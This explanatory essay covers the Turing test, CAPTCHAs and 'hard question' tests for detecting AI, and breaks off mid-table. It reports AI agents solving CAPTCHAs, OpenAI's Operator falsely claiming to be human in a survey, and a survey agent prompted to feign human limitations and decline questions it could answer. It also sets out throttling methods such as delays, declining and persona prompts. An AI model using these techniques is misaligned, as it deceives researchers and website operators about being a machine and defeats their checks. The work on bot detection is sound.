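# Telling machines from people when machines can do more: hard questions, deliberate underperformance and what replaces the Turing test

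## The imitation game and the two ways a machine can fail it

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Its descendants are now used to tell people from software on websites, in surveys and on social platforms. For most of that history, testers set a task that almost anyone could do and expected a machine to fail. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have made this harder because they now do many written tasks better than most people. Some testers therefore ask a question that a person could hardly answer and treat a good answer as the sign of a machine. A model can avoid detection by answering slowly, making a mistake or saying that it doesn't know.

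### Turing's rules

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. In the version that became standard, the interrogator converses with one machine and one person, both out of sight, and must decide which is the person. The two hidden parties are called witnesses, Turing's own word. Typing prevents voices and bodies from affecting the decision, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

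In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said that the interrogator could ask anything and that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Playing dumb has therefore been within the rules from the beginning. Turing did put one limit on the interrogator, who was not supposed to be an expert on machines. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads the game as a thought experiment aimed at critics who were too sure of human superiority, and an ordinary judge makes sense on that reading. But the limit is a handicap for anyone who needs to catch a machine, because a person who knows how language models behave can think of questions that would not occur to others.

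In 1950 Turing also mentioned a form of the game with only one witness, comparing it to the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot-fashion. The 1952 broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* developed this into a test in which a jury questions one hidden party at a time, over many rounds, and that party is sometimes a man. Proudfoot's entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records Turing's worry that, without real people in some rounds, jurors afraid of looking foolish would say "machine" every time without giving it proper thought.

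In the three-party game, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and can compare them. A judge with only one witness can't make that comparison and needs some prior idea of how common machines are. Most real cases have only one witness. For example, a moderator reviews a suspicious account without a known human to compare it with.

### What counts as passing

Turing never fixed a pass mark, but he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many readers have treated this forecast as the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether machines can do this well from the conceptual question of whether doing so would show any degree of thought. In 1952 Turing gave a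 far more cautious estimate of at least 100 years for a game with no questions barred.

On another reading, the machine passes if it does better than chance at persuading the interrogator that it is the human. A further reading uses the original game as the benchmark, so the machine passes if interrogators misidentify it about as often as they misidentify a man posing as a woman. Jack Copeland defends this last reading in a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, though some biographers have dismissed the man-and-woman game as a red herring.

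Recent experiments with the three-party game mostly report a win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Turing's forecast amounts to a win rate of at least 30%. At 50%, the interrogator does no better than chance. A rate well above 50% is an odd kind of success, because interrogators are telling the two witnesses apart but labelling them the wrong way round, and anyone who knew of this pattern could reverse the guess.

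When the judge questions only one witness, 50% is not the benchmark, because judges do not always accept real people as human. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which interrogators accepted real people as human only 67% of the time, so a machine had to reach 67% to match them.

Turing treated success in the game as a sufficient sign of thinking, but not a necessary one. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that it lost. A machine that loses therefore does not necessarily lack anything.

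### Falling short and going too far

A machine can fail the imitation game by doing worse than a person would, such as by missing a joke, misreading a picture or losing track of the conversation. It can also fail by doing better, such as by knowing too much or answering too fast. Turing considered this possibility, using the example of a machine exposed by the accuracy of its arithmetic. This second kind of failure was mostly theoretical while programs could barely hold a conversation.

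Each kind of exposure has its own kind of test. A human-easy test is one that people pass and testers expect machines to fail. A hard-question test is one that machines can pass and testers expect people to fail, so success points to a machine. Both depend on a gap between human and machine ability. Progress in AI closes that gap for human-easy tests and opens it for hard-question tests. However, a machine can deliberately fail a hard-question test, whereas it cannot pass a human-easy test if it lacks the ability required.

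### CAPTCHAs, the human-easy test in daily use

The CAPTCHA is a human-easy test that most people have taken. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines it as a program that generates and grades tests which most humans can pass and current computer programs can't. One of the paper's motivating cases was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their university, students at MIT responded with their own, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032. No other school reached 1,000. The search engine AltaVista had already used slightly distorted characters to stop programs from registering web pages, and Yahoo adopted a distorted-word test to protect its free email accounts.

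Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with a probability greater than η could be used to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. If α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, at least 95% of people must pass more than nine times in ten, and a program may pass more than one time in ten only if it could be used to solve such a problem. The test's code must be public, and only the random choices behind each puzzle stay secret.

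A CAPTCHA relies on a problem that is hard for programs, and "hard" here means only that researchers agree it is. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can prove that no program can pass a test that people can pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. They also noted that many in the field expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They saw a benefit either way, because a CAPTCHA keeps programs out until someone breaks it, and breaking it advances the science.

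As long as some gap remains, repetition widens it. If the best program passes one puzzle with probability 0.10, it passes two in a row with probability 0.01. People pay for this as well, since someone who passes 90% of single puzzles clears two in a row only 81% of the time. A better scheme sets *m* puzzles and lets through anyone who passes more than *k* of them. To bring both kinds of error below a chosen level ε, the number of puzzles needed is at most of the order of

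ln(1/ε) / (β − η)².

The bound on the number of puzzles is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises quickly as programs catch up with people. If people stay at 90% while programs improve from 10% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 and the bound grows 64-fold. Once programs match people, adding more puzzles doesn't help.

### From distorted words to risk scores

The gap did shrink. Google's reCAPTCHA service originally required every user to type out distorted text, but Google's research found that AI could read even the most difficult distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, as SiliconANGLE (2014) reported. In December 2014, *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) announced a checkbox to replace the typing test. The system behind it assessed the user's behaviour "before, during and after" the encounter, according to Shet, quoted in eWeek's *Google Kills the CAPTCHA, Sort Of*.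 A puzzle appeared only when this assessment was inconclusive. Google said about half of users got through with a single click.

Image puzzles stopped working, as text puzzles had, once deep learning could recognise what was in the pictures. Google's *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (2018) then announced a version with no challenge. The software runs in the background and scores how suspicious an interaction looks, and the site's owner decides how to respond. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move away from problems that are easy for people and hard for machines. The remaining tasks are easy for both, and detection depends on anomalies in behaviour.

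The most recent step came in April 2026, when *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presented a platform that scores risk and lets a site set rules for AI agents (programs that operate browsers and other software on someone's behalf). When traffic looks fraudulent, the site can show a QR code that requires a human to respond. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* identified this QR code as the successor to image grids. Google calls the challenge "AI-resistant", but the stated aim is to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile, which is more modest than setting a problem no machine can solve.

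### How well agents now solve the puzzles

Many sites still use puzzles. In *HLL* (June 2026), Song, Su and colleagues measured how much protection these puzzles give. HLL (Humanity's Last Line of Verification) is a benchmark of ten families of interactive CAPTCHA, on which eight models worked as agents. Each model saw a rendered page, clicked, dragged or typed, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps or time. The table gives average success rates in per cent for the five leading models under four conditions. The number of puzzle families varies by column because not every family has a harder variant or a check on the agent's actions.

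| Model | Clean page (10 families) | Cluttered page (10) | Harder variants (5) | Actions checked (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Distorted text is no longer a barrier. Four of these models read it perfectly and Grok-4 scored 98%. The hardest task on a clean page was clicking a series of icons in a given order. Opus 4.6 succeeded 55.5% of the time and none of the others got past a third. Scores varied widely on restoring a picture by swapping misplaced tiles, with Opus 4.6 at 96.5%, Gemini at 54% and Sonnet at zero. Tighter tolerances also lowered scores sharply. Gemini solved 92% of ordinary slider puzzles but none of the hard ones. The stronger models usually identify the right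 answer but fail to place the cursor precisely or to keep track of a puzzle that changes with every move.

In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the log of the agent's actions looked like a genuine attempt at the puzzle. For instance, a dragged piece had to travel without sudden jumps, and a swap could move only a legal number of tiles. On the same eight families, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Although the benchmark is built on what machines can't do, one of its rules could also expose a machine by its regularity. In the tasks that involve clicking targets in order, it rejected attempts whose clicks all landed at nearly the same offset from the centre of the target, because a human hand scatters more than that. On the version with photographs, Opus 4.6 dropped from 96.5% to under 9%, though attempts with too few recorded clicks were also rejected, which may explain part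 of the fall.

Websites should take little comfort from these figures. The main results compare models only with one another, so they do not show the gap that matters, which is between models and people. Individual results also look noisy. GPT-5.4, for example, did better on sliders when the page was cluttered (100%) than when it was clean (68.5%). The checks on actions are simulated rules, and commercial systems use others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. A bot can also usually try again, and at 55.5% per attempt, an agent with three independent tries at the ordered icons would get through about nine times in ten.

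### What a test result is worth

When a test scores visitors instead of setting them a puzzle, someone has to choose the score above which a visitor is flagged as a machine, and that choice produces two kinds of error. If a site has 1,000 visitors and 100 of them are machines, the base rate, which is the share of machines before any testing, is 10%. If the test flags 80 of the 100 machines and 45 of the 900 people, the 45 people are false positives and the 20 machines it misses are false negatives.

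The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change the site's estimate that a visitor is a machine. It is how many times more probable an observation is if the visitor is a machine than if it is a person. The test flags a machine with probability 0.80 and a person with probability 0.05, so the ratio for a flag is 16. Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test, 1 to 9, gives odds of 16 to 9. A flagged visitor therefore has a 64% probability of being a machine, and more than a third of flagged visitors are people.

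If machines make up only 1% of visitors, a flag from the same test raises the odds that a visitor is a machine from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of about 14%. A test that works tolerably on a site full of bots can therefore do mostly harm on a site with few.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21, which in the first example lowers the chance that a visitor is a machine from 10% to a little over 2%. An observation that is equally likely with a person or a machine has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the tester's estimate, however clever or clumsy the answer looks.

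### Reverse, inverted and the other way round

Terminology in this area is inconsistent, and the term *reverse Turing test* is easily confused with the hard-question test. In a reverse Turing test, a machine does the testing and a person has to prove they are human. Xu and colleagues use the term for the CAPTCHA, which is probably its most common meaning.

Watt proposed the *inverted Turing test* in 1996, and Rathi and colleagues quote the proposal. Here too the machine acts as the judge, but it is also the one being tested. It passes if its verdicts match a human observer's, so it should be fooled by any machine that would fool a human interrogator. Watt wanted to measure what he called naive psychology, the innate tendency to recognise minds like one's own. Rathi and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge transcripts in this way, use "reverse" and "inverted" interchangeably, so a reader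 can't tell from the word alone which test a writer means.

A hard-question test keeps these roles. The interrogator can be a person or a program, and the witness is still under suspicion, but a good answer now suggests that the witness is a machine. Xu and colleagues observe that AI progress has produced a growing class of tasks that machines handle easily and people cannot finish in the time allowed. A CAPTCHA cannot use these tasks because it is meant to let people in, so Xu and colleagues use them to admit AI agents instead. A tester can also use them to catch machines, provided that people are not penalized for failing, and one such task among twenty ordinary questions is enough.

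## Asking what only a machine can answer, and how a model holds back

Testers who run out of tasks that machines fail can turn to tasks that people fail. The argument for such a hard-question test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tasks are beyond any person in the time allowed.
2. A machine can do these tasks.
3. A machine will do them if someone asks it to.
4. So a witness who succeeds is a machine, and a witness who fails is a person.

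If no person can do a task, a witness who does it must be a machine, and the tester can conclude this without knowing anything else about machines. To conclude that a witness who fails is a person, the tester must also assume that machines can do the task and will do it when asked. A machine that holds back makes only this second inference unreliable. But testers rely on that inference most of the time, because nearly every witness fails a hard question and the tester must then decide whether to let that witness through.

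### An open problem as a test question

Some mathematical tasks are now clearly beyond any witness. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems in the batch. One is whether any procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version with fractions had stayed open. The model's answer runs to 62 pages. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI as saying that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

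So a machine has done some tasks that no person could do during a typed conversation. But an open problem would make a poor test question, even for a machine that did its best. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, so it fully solved about 234, or 6% of the problems. Because the model fails about 94% of the time, a witness's failure to solve an open problem would be weak evidence that the witness is human. The model also needed an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which is too long for a chat. And the interrogator has to be able to recognise a right answer. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, while the others need an expert to check them.

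A hard question is therefore usable only if a machine can answer it correctly nearly every time, within seconds, and the interrogator can check the answer immediately. Such questions are much easier than open problems.

### Questions short enough for a chat

*Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents FLAIR, a framework that aims to expose a chatbot with one question. Some of its questions are easy for people and others are hard for them. Some of the hard questions test memory, by asking for every item in a long list, such as the capitals of all the US states, or for an obscure fact, such as the weight in grams of the world's heaviest lemon. The rest ask for the product of two four-digit numbers. Wang and colleagues attributed a list to a machine if it covered more than 95% of the correct items. For the multiplications, they accepted any answer within 10% of the true product.

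Ten people each answered ten questions of each type, with a limit of ten seconds per question meant to stop them from searching the web or using a calculator. They got 6% of the memory questions and 2% of the multiplications right. GPT-4 scored 99% on both, and even Vicuna-13b, a small open model, scored 93% and 100%.

The gap is enormous, but the human figures are less reliable than they look. Each percentage rests on 100 answers from ten people, so the 2% is two correct products. The 10% tolerance also lets people succeed by rounding. Someone asked for 4,817 × 6,238 can multiply 5,000 by 6,000 and be off by less than 0.2%. Wang and colleagues note that people often replied that they didn't know, so the 2% probably reflects willingness to try as well as ability. People might score higher if offered a prize.

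Some specialists may also be able to answer these questions. A film historian, for example, might list a great many films of the 1970s, one of the categories that Wang and colleagues suggest. Without a strict time limit, a person with a search engine or a chatbot in another window can answer almost anything, so a good answer would show only that a machine was involved somewhere. The premise that no person can do the task therefore covers only unaided people without special knowledge, and hard questions can wrongly flag anyone else as a machine.

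Still, a correct answer to these questions was strong evidence of a machine, at least for the models and people in this study. Failure is harder to interpret, because FLAIR's own example of a human reply to a hard question is "I don't know", and any language model can produce those words. Wang and colleagues put their questions to models that had no reason to hide that they were machines, so they measured whether the models could answer, not whether a model posing as a person would.

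### Turing's arithmetic

Turing answered a version of the hard-question argument in 1950, with arithmetic as the hard task. He was replying to people who claimed that machines cannot make mistakes. He took the most sensible version of their claim to be that an interrogator could set both witnesses some arithmetic and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right. It would make deliberate mistakes, which its programmer had designed to confuse the interrogator.

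One of the specimen questions earlier in the paper fits this reply. The interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error or say whether the witness is a person or a machine. Gonçalves assumes it is the machine, and takes the slip as a sign that Turing wanted machines to be free to make mistakes, especially while they learn. Whether Turing planned the slip or made it himself by accident, it is a very human one, since anyone who forgets to carry the one from the tens column into the hundreds gets 105621.

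Turing remarked that a faulty machine would probably reveal itself by choosing an unsuitable kind of mistake. For example, 12 and 105621 are both wrong answers to 34957 + 70764, but no adult who was trying would answer 12.

He worked through a related case later in the paper, with two machines in place of a machine and a person. A differential analyser is a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, so its answers vary slightly. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print, but it can give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among five values:

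| Value given | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The digital computer could have given π to many more places, but it imitates the cruder machine by reproducing the spread of that machine's errors. It is right about as often and wrong by about as much, so an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. To pass for a person by making mistakes, a model has to reproduce the spread of human errors.

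Turing kept returning to the idea that an intelligent machine may err. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) finds it already present in a version of the game that he based on chess in 1948. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) recounts that in the 1952 broadcast he gave two examples of tricks he would allow, waiting a bit before answering and making spelling mistakes.

Some scholars doubt that Turing would have accepted a machine with mistakes built in for the test. Towards the end of his 1950 paper, he says that a machine prepared by teaching would acquire human fallibility naturally, without special "coaching". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Gonçalves also treats learning as central, and quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing said that a machine elaborate enough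 to handle any range of tests would still not be adequate proof. Such a machine would keep repeating one kind of error, unable to correct it, and so reveal that it was a machine.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic passage, which describes a machine programmed for the game and making calculated mistakes. Perhaps Turing thought that deliberate errors were a fair answer to a shallow trick by the interrogator but poor evidence of thought. Either way, the dispute is about what passing the test would prove. A moderator who wants to know whether software is running an account doesn't need to distinguish learnt errors from planned ones. The 1951 warning is still good practical advice for the moderator, because repeating the same wrong step in sum after sum doesn't look human, even though a single wrong sum does.

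### Artificial stupidity

Programmers took up the idea as soon as there were contests to win. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition for the most human-like program, was first held in Boston in November 1991, and a program that did well there used carefully calculated typing errors. *The Economist* covered the event in 1992 under the title "Artificial Stupidity" and asked who needs a machine that can't type. At the same contest, judges repeatedly mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Kabbach cites both episodes. Judges were already taking mistakes as a sign of a person and deep knowledge as a sign of a machine before language models existed.

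Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call an AI artificially stupid on a task when its makers deliberately limit it to match a human's ability at that task. Their examples extend beyond Turing tests. Designers of shooting games make computer-controlled opponents miss their first shot, which warns the player where the attack is coming from. Google's Duplex, which booked appointments by phone, said "uh" in its 2018 demonstration, though it could have made the booking without doing so.

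Most of the Loebner programs fit the definition badly, because they had little ability that could be limited. A.L.I.C.E., which won the prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004, picked its replies from a long list of canned answers. Eugene Goostman, which convinced 33% of judges at a 2014 contest, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, and judges forgave its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves say that the deliberate mistakes in such contests hid an even greater gap in intelligence.

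Goostman's character excused things that the program really could not do. A current model can name the capital of South Dakota, so if it replies that it doesn't know, it is feigning inability. Feigned inability is a refusal, an error or a claim of ignorance that a capable system gives to look human. An interrogator who sees only the reply cannot tell whether it came from a program that lacks the ability, a model that is hiding it, or a boy who really doesn't know.

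### What a model can hold back

Throttling means limiting a model's speed, knowledge or accuracy to a human level. It can be done in several ways, and an interrogator can watch for all of them.

The simplest way for a machine to hold back is to work out its answer and send it later. *What's up with ChatGPT and the Turing Test?*, an online discussion, says that the speed problem "could be handled with an artificial delay". The delay has to suit the question. In Turing's example, the witness takes 30 seconds to do an addition and 15 to choose a chess move, but a person asked for their name would need far less time. Researchers have since built reply delays into their experiments with chatbots.

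Hard questions distinguish machines from people mainly by their knowledge. People know a good deal about a few subjects and almost nothing about most, whereas a language model can answer some questions about nearly everything. It can hide this by declining to answer, but it has to judge when to decline. To avoid flagging real people, a tester picks a question that practically nobody can answer. But the more obviously a question is beyond everyone, the more easily a model can recognise it as one to decline. A request for all fifty state capitals in ten seconds is easy to recognise. A question that perhaps a third of adults could answer is much harder to judge, and models estimate what people know only imperfectly. A persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, makes the judgement easier by giving the model someone specific to imitate.

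Limiting a model's accuracy is harder than limiting its knowledge because the model must produce a plausible wrong answer instead of none. Kabbach insists that a machine would have to make the same mistakes that ordinary people make, and he regards finding out what those are as a serious scientific challenge.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue for the same conclusion more formally. Suppose someone had a complete specification of human limits, covering whether a person could answer each possible question in a given time and what the person would probably say. A machine could pass the Turing test by following it, so writing it must be at least as hard as passing the test, which they class among the hardest problems in AI.

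The argument is sound, but it concerns every question an interrogator might ask. A model facing one hard question needs only one entry from the specification, and that entry is nearly always that the person doesn't know, so refusing is an easier disguise than giving a wrong answer. Turing's witness needed a believable wrong sum because almost any adult can add two five-digit numbers with some effort, and a refusal would have looked a little odd, whereas nobody expects a person to attempt an answer when asked the weight of a lemon.

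Style covers spelling, wording, length and small signs of effort, such as Duplex's "uh". Kabbach cites a study of English-language examinations in which only 10.7% of essays by native speakers contained no spelling mistake. If a model never misspelt a word, a flawless essay would be about nine times as probable from the model as from one of these writers. Spelling checkers must have lowered that ratio for online writing. In practical Turing tests at the University of Reading in 2008 and at Bletchley Park in 2012, one judge correctly identified a human whose messages were stilted and full of spelling mistakes. The organisers concluded that an occasional mistake seems to add human credibility.

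To pass as human, a machine has to limit its speed, style and accuracy consistently. A machine that waits half a minute, misspells "multiply" and then gives the exact product of two eight-digit numbers has disguised its speed and style but not its accuracy. An interrogator who looked only at typing errors would miss the inconsistency.

### Waiting and computing less

Delaying an answer changes only when it arrives, because the system has already done all the work. Another way to hold a model back is to limit its computation, which makes it less capable for that reply. People often confuse the two because both sound like slowing a machine down.

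The difference is clearest in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Decoder, said that the company's o1 model thought for seconds, its Deep Research system for minutes and a later experimental mathematics model for hours. The extra time lets the models solve harder problems. If an operator cuts that time, the model will fail more of those problems, but it will also reply sooner, which makes it look less human, so the operator would have to add a delay as well.

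Reducing a model's computation also doesn't make it ignorant in the ways people are. Vicuna-13b was small even by 2023 standards, yet it answered 93% of FLAIR's memory questions correctly, while people answered 6%. A model can recall a list of capitals without any reasoning steps. Cutting its reasoning removes its ability to do long derivations, which few people could do anyway, but keeps the encyclopaedic memory that shows it is a machine.

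Trazzi and Yampolskiy met this difficulty while working on AI safety. To keep AI systems from far exceeding human ability, they recommended caps on processing speed, working memory and storage. They put the safe limit for storage at 10 gigabytes, partly because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12, and a system storing all of it would have direct access to far more than any person knows. But they conceded that a machine with limited hardware might work at human speed and still think far better than people do, so they wanted limits in the software as well.

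For their purpose, it matters a great deal whether a system lacks an ability or has it and isn't using it, since the system could start using it later. An interrogator in a chat can't see the difference. The same reply of "no idea, sorry" after the same twenty seconds may come from a person who doesn't know, a model with too little computation to find out, or a model that had the answer in the first second.

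### A fast system can wait

A machine can pass as a person by holding back, but a person can't pass as a machine that way. Turing noticed this when he considered whether his game was unfair to machines. He wrote that if a man tried to pass himself off as the machine, his slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine can deliberately be just as slow and inaccurate.

An operator can add a delay to match a person's response time, but only if the system is at least as fast as the person. If the system needs *m* seconds to produce an answer and a person would take *h* seconds, the delay has to be *h* − *m*, which can't be negative. For Turing's sum, a computer needs a tiny fraction of a second and the person about 30 seconds, so the operator can add a delay of almost 30 seconds. If an agent needs a minute to click a few icons that a person clicks in five seconds,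 adding a delay can't hide the difference.

The same holds for ability. Someone who can answer correctly can choose to give a wrong answer or none, but deciding to answer correctly doesn't help someone who lacks the ability. So interactive puzzles still stop some agents, but any agent can get past a question that only a machine could answer, either by failing it on purpose or by not knowing the answer.

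Despite this asymmetry, the imitator still has to know roughly where human ability lies. Turing declined to investigate the theory of the game and assumed that a machine's best strategy was to give the answers that a man would naturally give. Human ability is easy to estimate in arithmetic but harder in many other subjects.

### When machines answer anyway

Although holding back is easy, hard questions still catch some machines because most models answer what they are asked. Developers build assistants to be useful, which means giving the best answer they have. A participant in the online discussion of ChatGPT joked that, as a judge, he would ask the witness for a rap song about Turing tests and guess that it was ChatGPT if it succeeded. Others in the thread pointed out that ChatGPT would say it was an AI anyway.

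Kabbach turns this into a general argument. He reads the Turing test as a test of average human behaviour, mistakes included. Developers train models like ChatGPT towards exceptional and correct behaviour, so he thinks these models are unlikely to pass. He cites a 2025 study by Restrepo Echavarría in which GPT-4 failed because it was "too smart", even after a good deal of adjustment. But Kabbach adds that nothing prevents developers from training the same models to make mistakes as people do. Businesses have little reason to pay for that, since spelling mistakes lose them sales and credibility, but someone who wanted a chatbot to pose as a person on a forum would have a strong reason to.

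The premise that a machine will do what someone asks is therefore fairly accurate for products in their default state, but it fails when the operator has thought about detection. A tester who relies on hard questions is assuming that the operator has been careless. That may be reasonable in some settings, such as a low-paid survey that bots fill in by the thousand. How useful the questions are depends on how many operators are careless, and the likelihood ratio can be used to work this out.

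### What a failure is worth

Suppose people complete a hard task 0.5% of the time, a model doing its best completes it 99% of the time, and a throttled version of the same model completes it 2% of the time. Before the test, the tester thinks there is a 10% chance the witness is a machine. The witness then fails the task.

If all the machines are unthrottled, a machine fails with probability 0.01 and a person with probability 0.995. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.01 / 0.995, or about 0.01. A failure therefore lowers the odds that the witness is a machine from 1:9 to about 1:900, or a chance of about 0.1%. The tester can accept the witness as human with some confidence.

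If the machines are throttled, a machine fails with probability 0.98. The ratio becomes 0.98 / 0.995, or about 0.985, so a failure lowers the chance that the witness is a machine only from 10% to 9.9%.

The table adds a case where half of the machines are throttled and another where every machine declines to answer. The starting chance is 10% throughout.

| Machines the tester faces | Share that succeed | Ratio for a failure | Chance of a machine after a failure | Chance of a machine after a success |
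|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthrottled | 99% | 0.010 | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Half throttled | 50.5% | 0.497 | 5.2% | 91.8% |
| Throttled | 2% | 0.985 | 9.9% | 30.8% |
| Always decline | 0% | 1.005 | 10.0% | 0% |

Success is still some evidence that a witness is a machine, because the throttled model completes the task 2% of the time, four times the 0.5% rate for people. But among 1,000 witnesses, 100 of them machines, only about two machines and four or five people would complete it. The test would miss about 98 of the 100 machines, and most of the witnesses it flagged would be people.

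The half-throttled case is probably closest to what a website or a survey company faces. In that case, failing the hard question roughly halves the chance that the witness is a machine. But the 50 or so machines that go undetected are almost all throttled, because the question has already caught the ones with careless operators. A second question of the same kind will therefore catch only about one in 50 of those that remain.

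Asking many more questions doesn't help much either. If a throttled model's answers are independent, 20 failures in a row lower the chance that the witness is a machine from 10% to only about 7.6%. All these figures also assume that the tester knows how often machines succeed, which requires knowing whether their operators have throttled them. A tester who wrongly assumes that the first row of the table applies will judge a throttled machine to be human with 99.9% confidence.

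In the last row, where machines always decline, a success would show that the witness was a person, which is the reverse of what the test assumes. A failure would barely raise suspicion, because people nearly always fail too. People do occasionally get a hard question right, so a model that refuses every one could be detected, but only after a great many questions. Easier questions would reveal it sooner. If half of all people can answer a question, a machine of this kind is twice as likely as a person to fail it. If the questions are independent, five such failures in a row raise the chance that the witness is such a machine from 10% to 78%.

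## Hard questions put to an AI survey respondent

Survey researchers already use hard questions to detect machines. They pay strangers to fill in questionnaires online and usually have only the answers and some technical records to tell them whether a respondent is human. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, estimated in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that an AI agent could complete a typical questionnaire for about five cents, while a standard survey pays $1.50. The study is also the most direct test so far of whether a machine will hide what it can do, because it gave such an agent six tasks that hardly any person could complete.

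### Why researchers adopted reverse shibboleths

Questionnaires have long contained attention checks, which may tell respondents to pick a particular answer or ask how many times they flew to the moon in the past year. Careless people fail these checks, and so did older bots, which clicked at random, but language models read the question and answer it correctly.

In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (2025), Martherus, Podkul and colleagues had OpenAI's browser agent Operator take a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. Operator passed every attention check and ignored an answer that the researchers had hidden in the page's code to catch software. When the survey asked whether it was an AI or a human, it answered that it was human every time, although no prompt had told it to lie.

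Since checks that people pass no longer caught the agent, Martherus and colleagues tried questions that people fail. A shibboleth is a question that only the intended respondents can answer, such as a diagnosis in a survey of physicians. They called the opposite a reverse shibboleth, a question that the intended respondents, here people, should get wrong. Operator answered two of their three reverse shibboleths correctly every time. The third asked for a short program in Fortran, a programming language that few people now use. Operator responded in three trials that it was not familiar with Fortran and wrote a correct program in all the other trials.

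The method worked, but nobody had told Operator, or the models in the FLAIR study, to hide what they knew. No people took the survey, so Martherus and colleagues could not estimate how many humans the questions would wrongly flag as AI.

### How Westwood's agent works

Westwood's agent has two layers. The outer one reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing. The inner one is a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments) that chooses the answers. Before each survey the system draws a persona at random, with an age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state, in proportions based on census estimates. The system gives the model this persona, the current question and all its earlier answers, which keeps the answers consistent from page to page.

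A single persona prompt of about 500 words governs the answers and gives no guidance on particular questions. It tells the model to stay consistent, keep written answers short and write at the persona's level of education. It also tells the model to show realistic human limitations, and this instruction makes it perform below its ability.

Westwood repeated each core experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time. The study covers 43,800 evaluated answers to 139 questions in 6,700 trials. To save time, Westwood generated these answers with the agent's inner layer alone, without running them through a survey page. The results therefore cover the agent's answers but don't test how well it imitates human mouse movements and typing.

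### Six tasks for 300 personas

Westwood based the hard tasks on earlier work by Martherus and colleagues and on conversations with researchers trying to detect bots. The table shows how often the agent declined each one.

| Task | Declined | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Write FORTRAN code | 100% | 0% |
| Quote the US Constitution exactly | 100% | 0% |
| Give the number of sunny days in Chicago in 1978 | 100% | 0% |
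| Translate into Mandarin | 99.7% | 0.3% |
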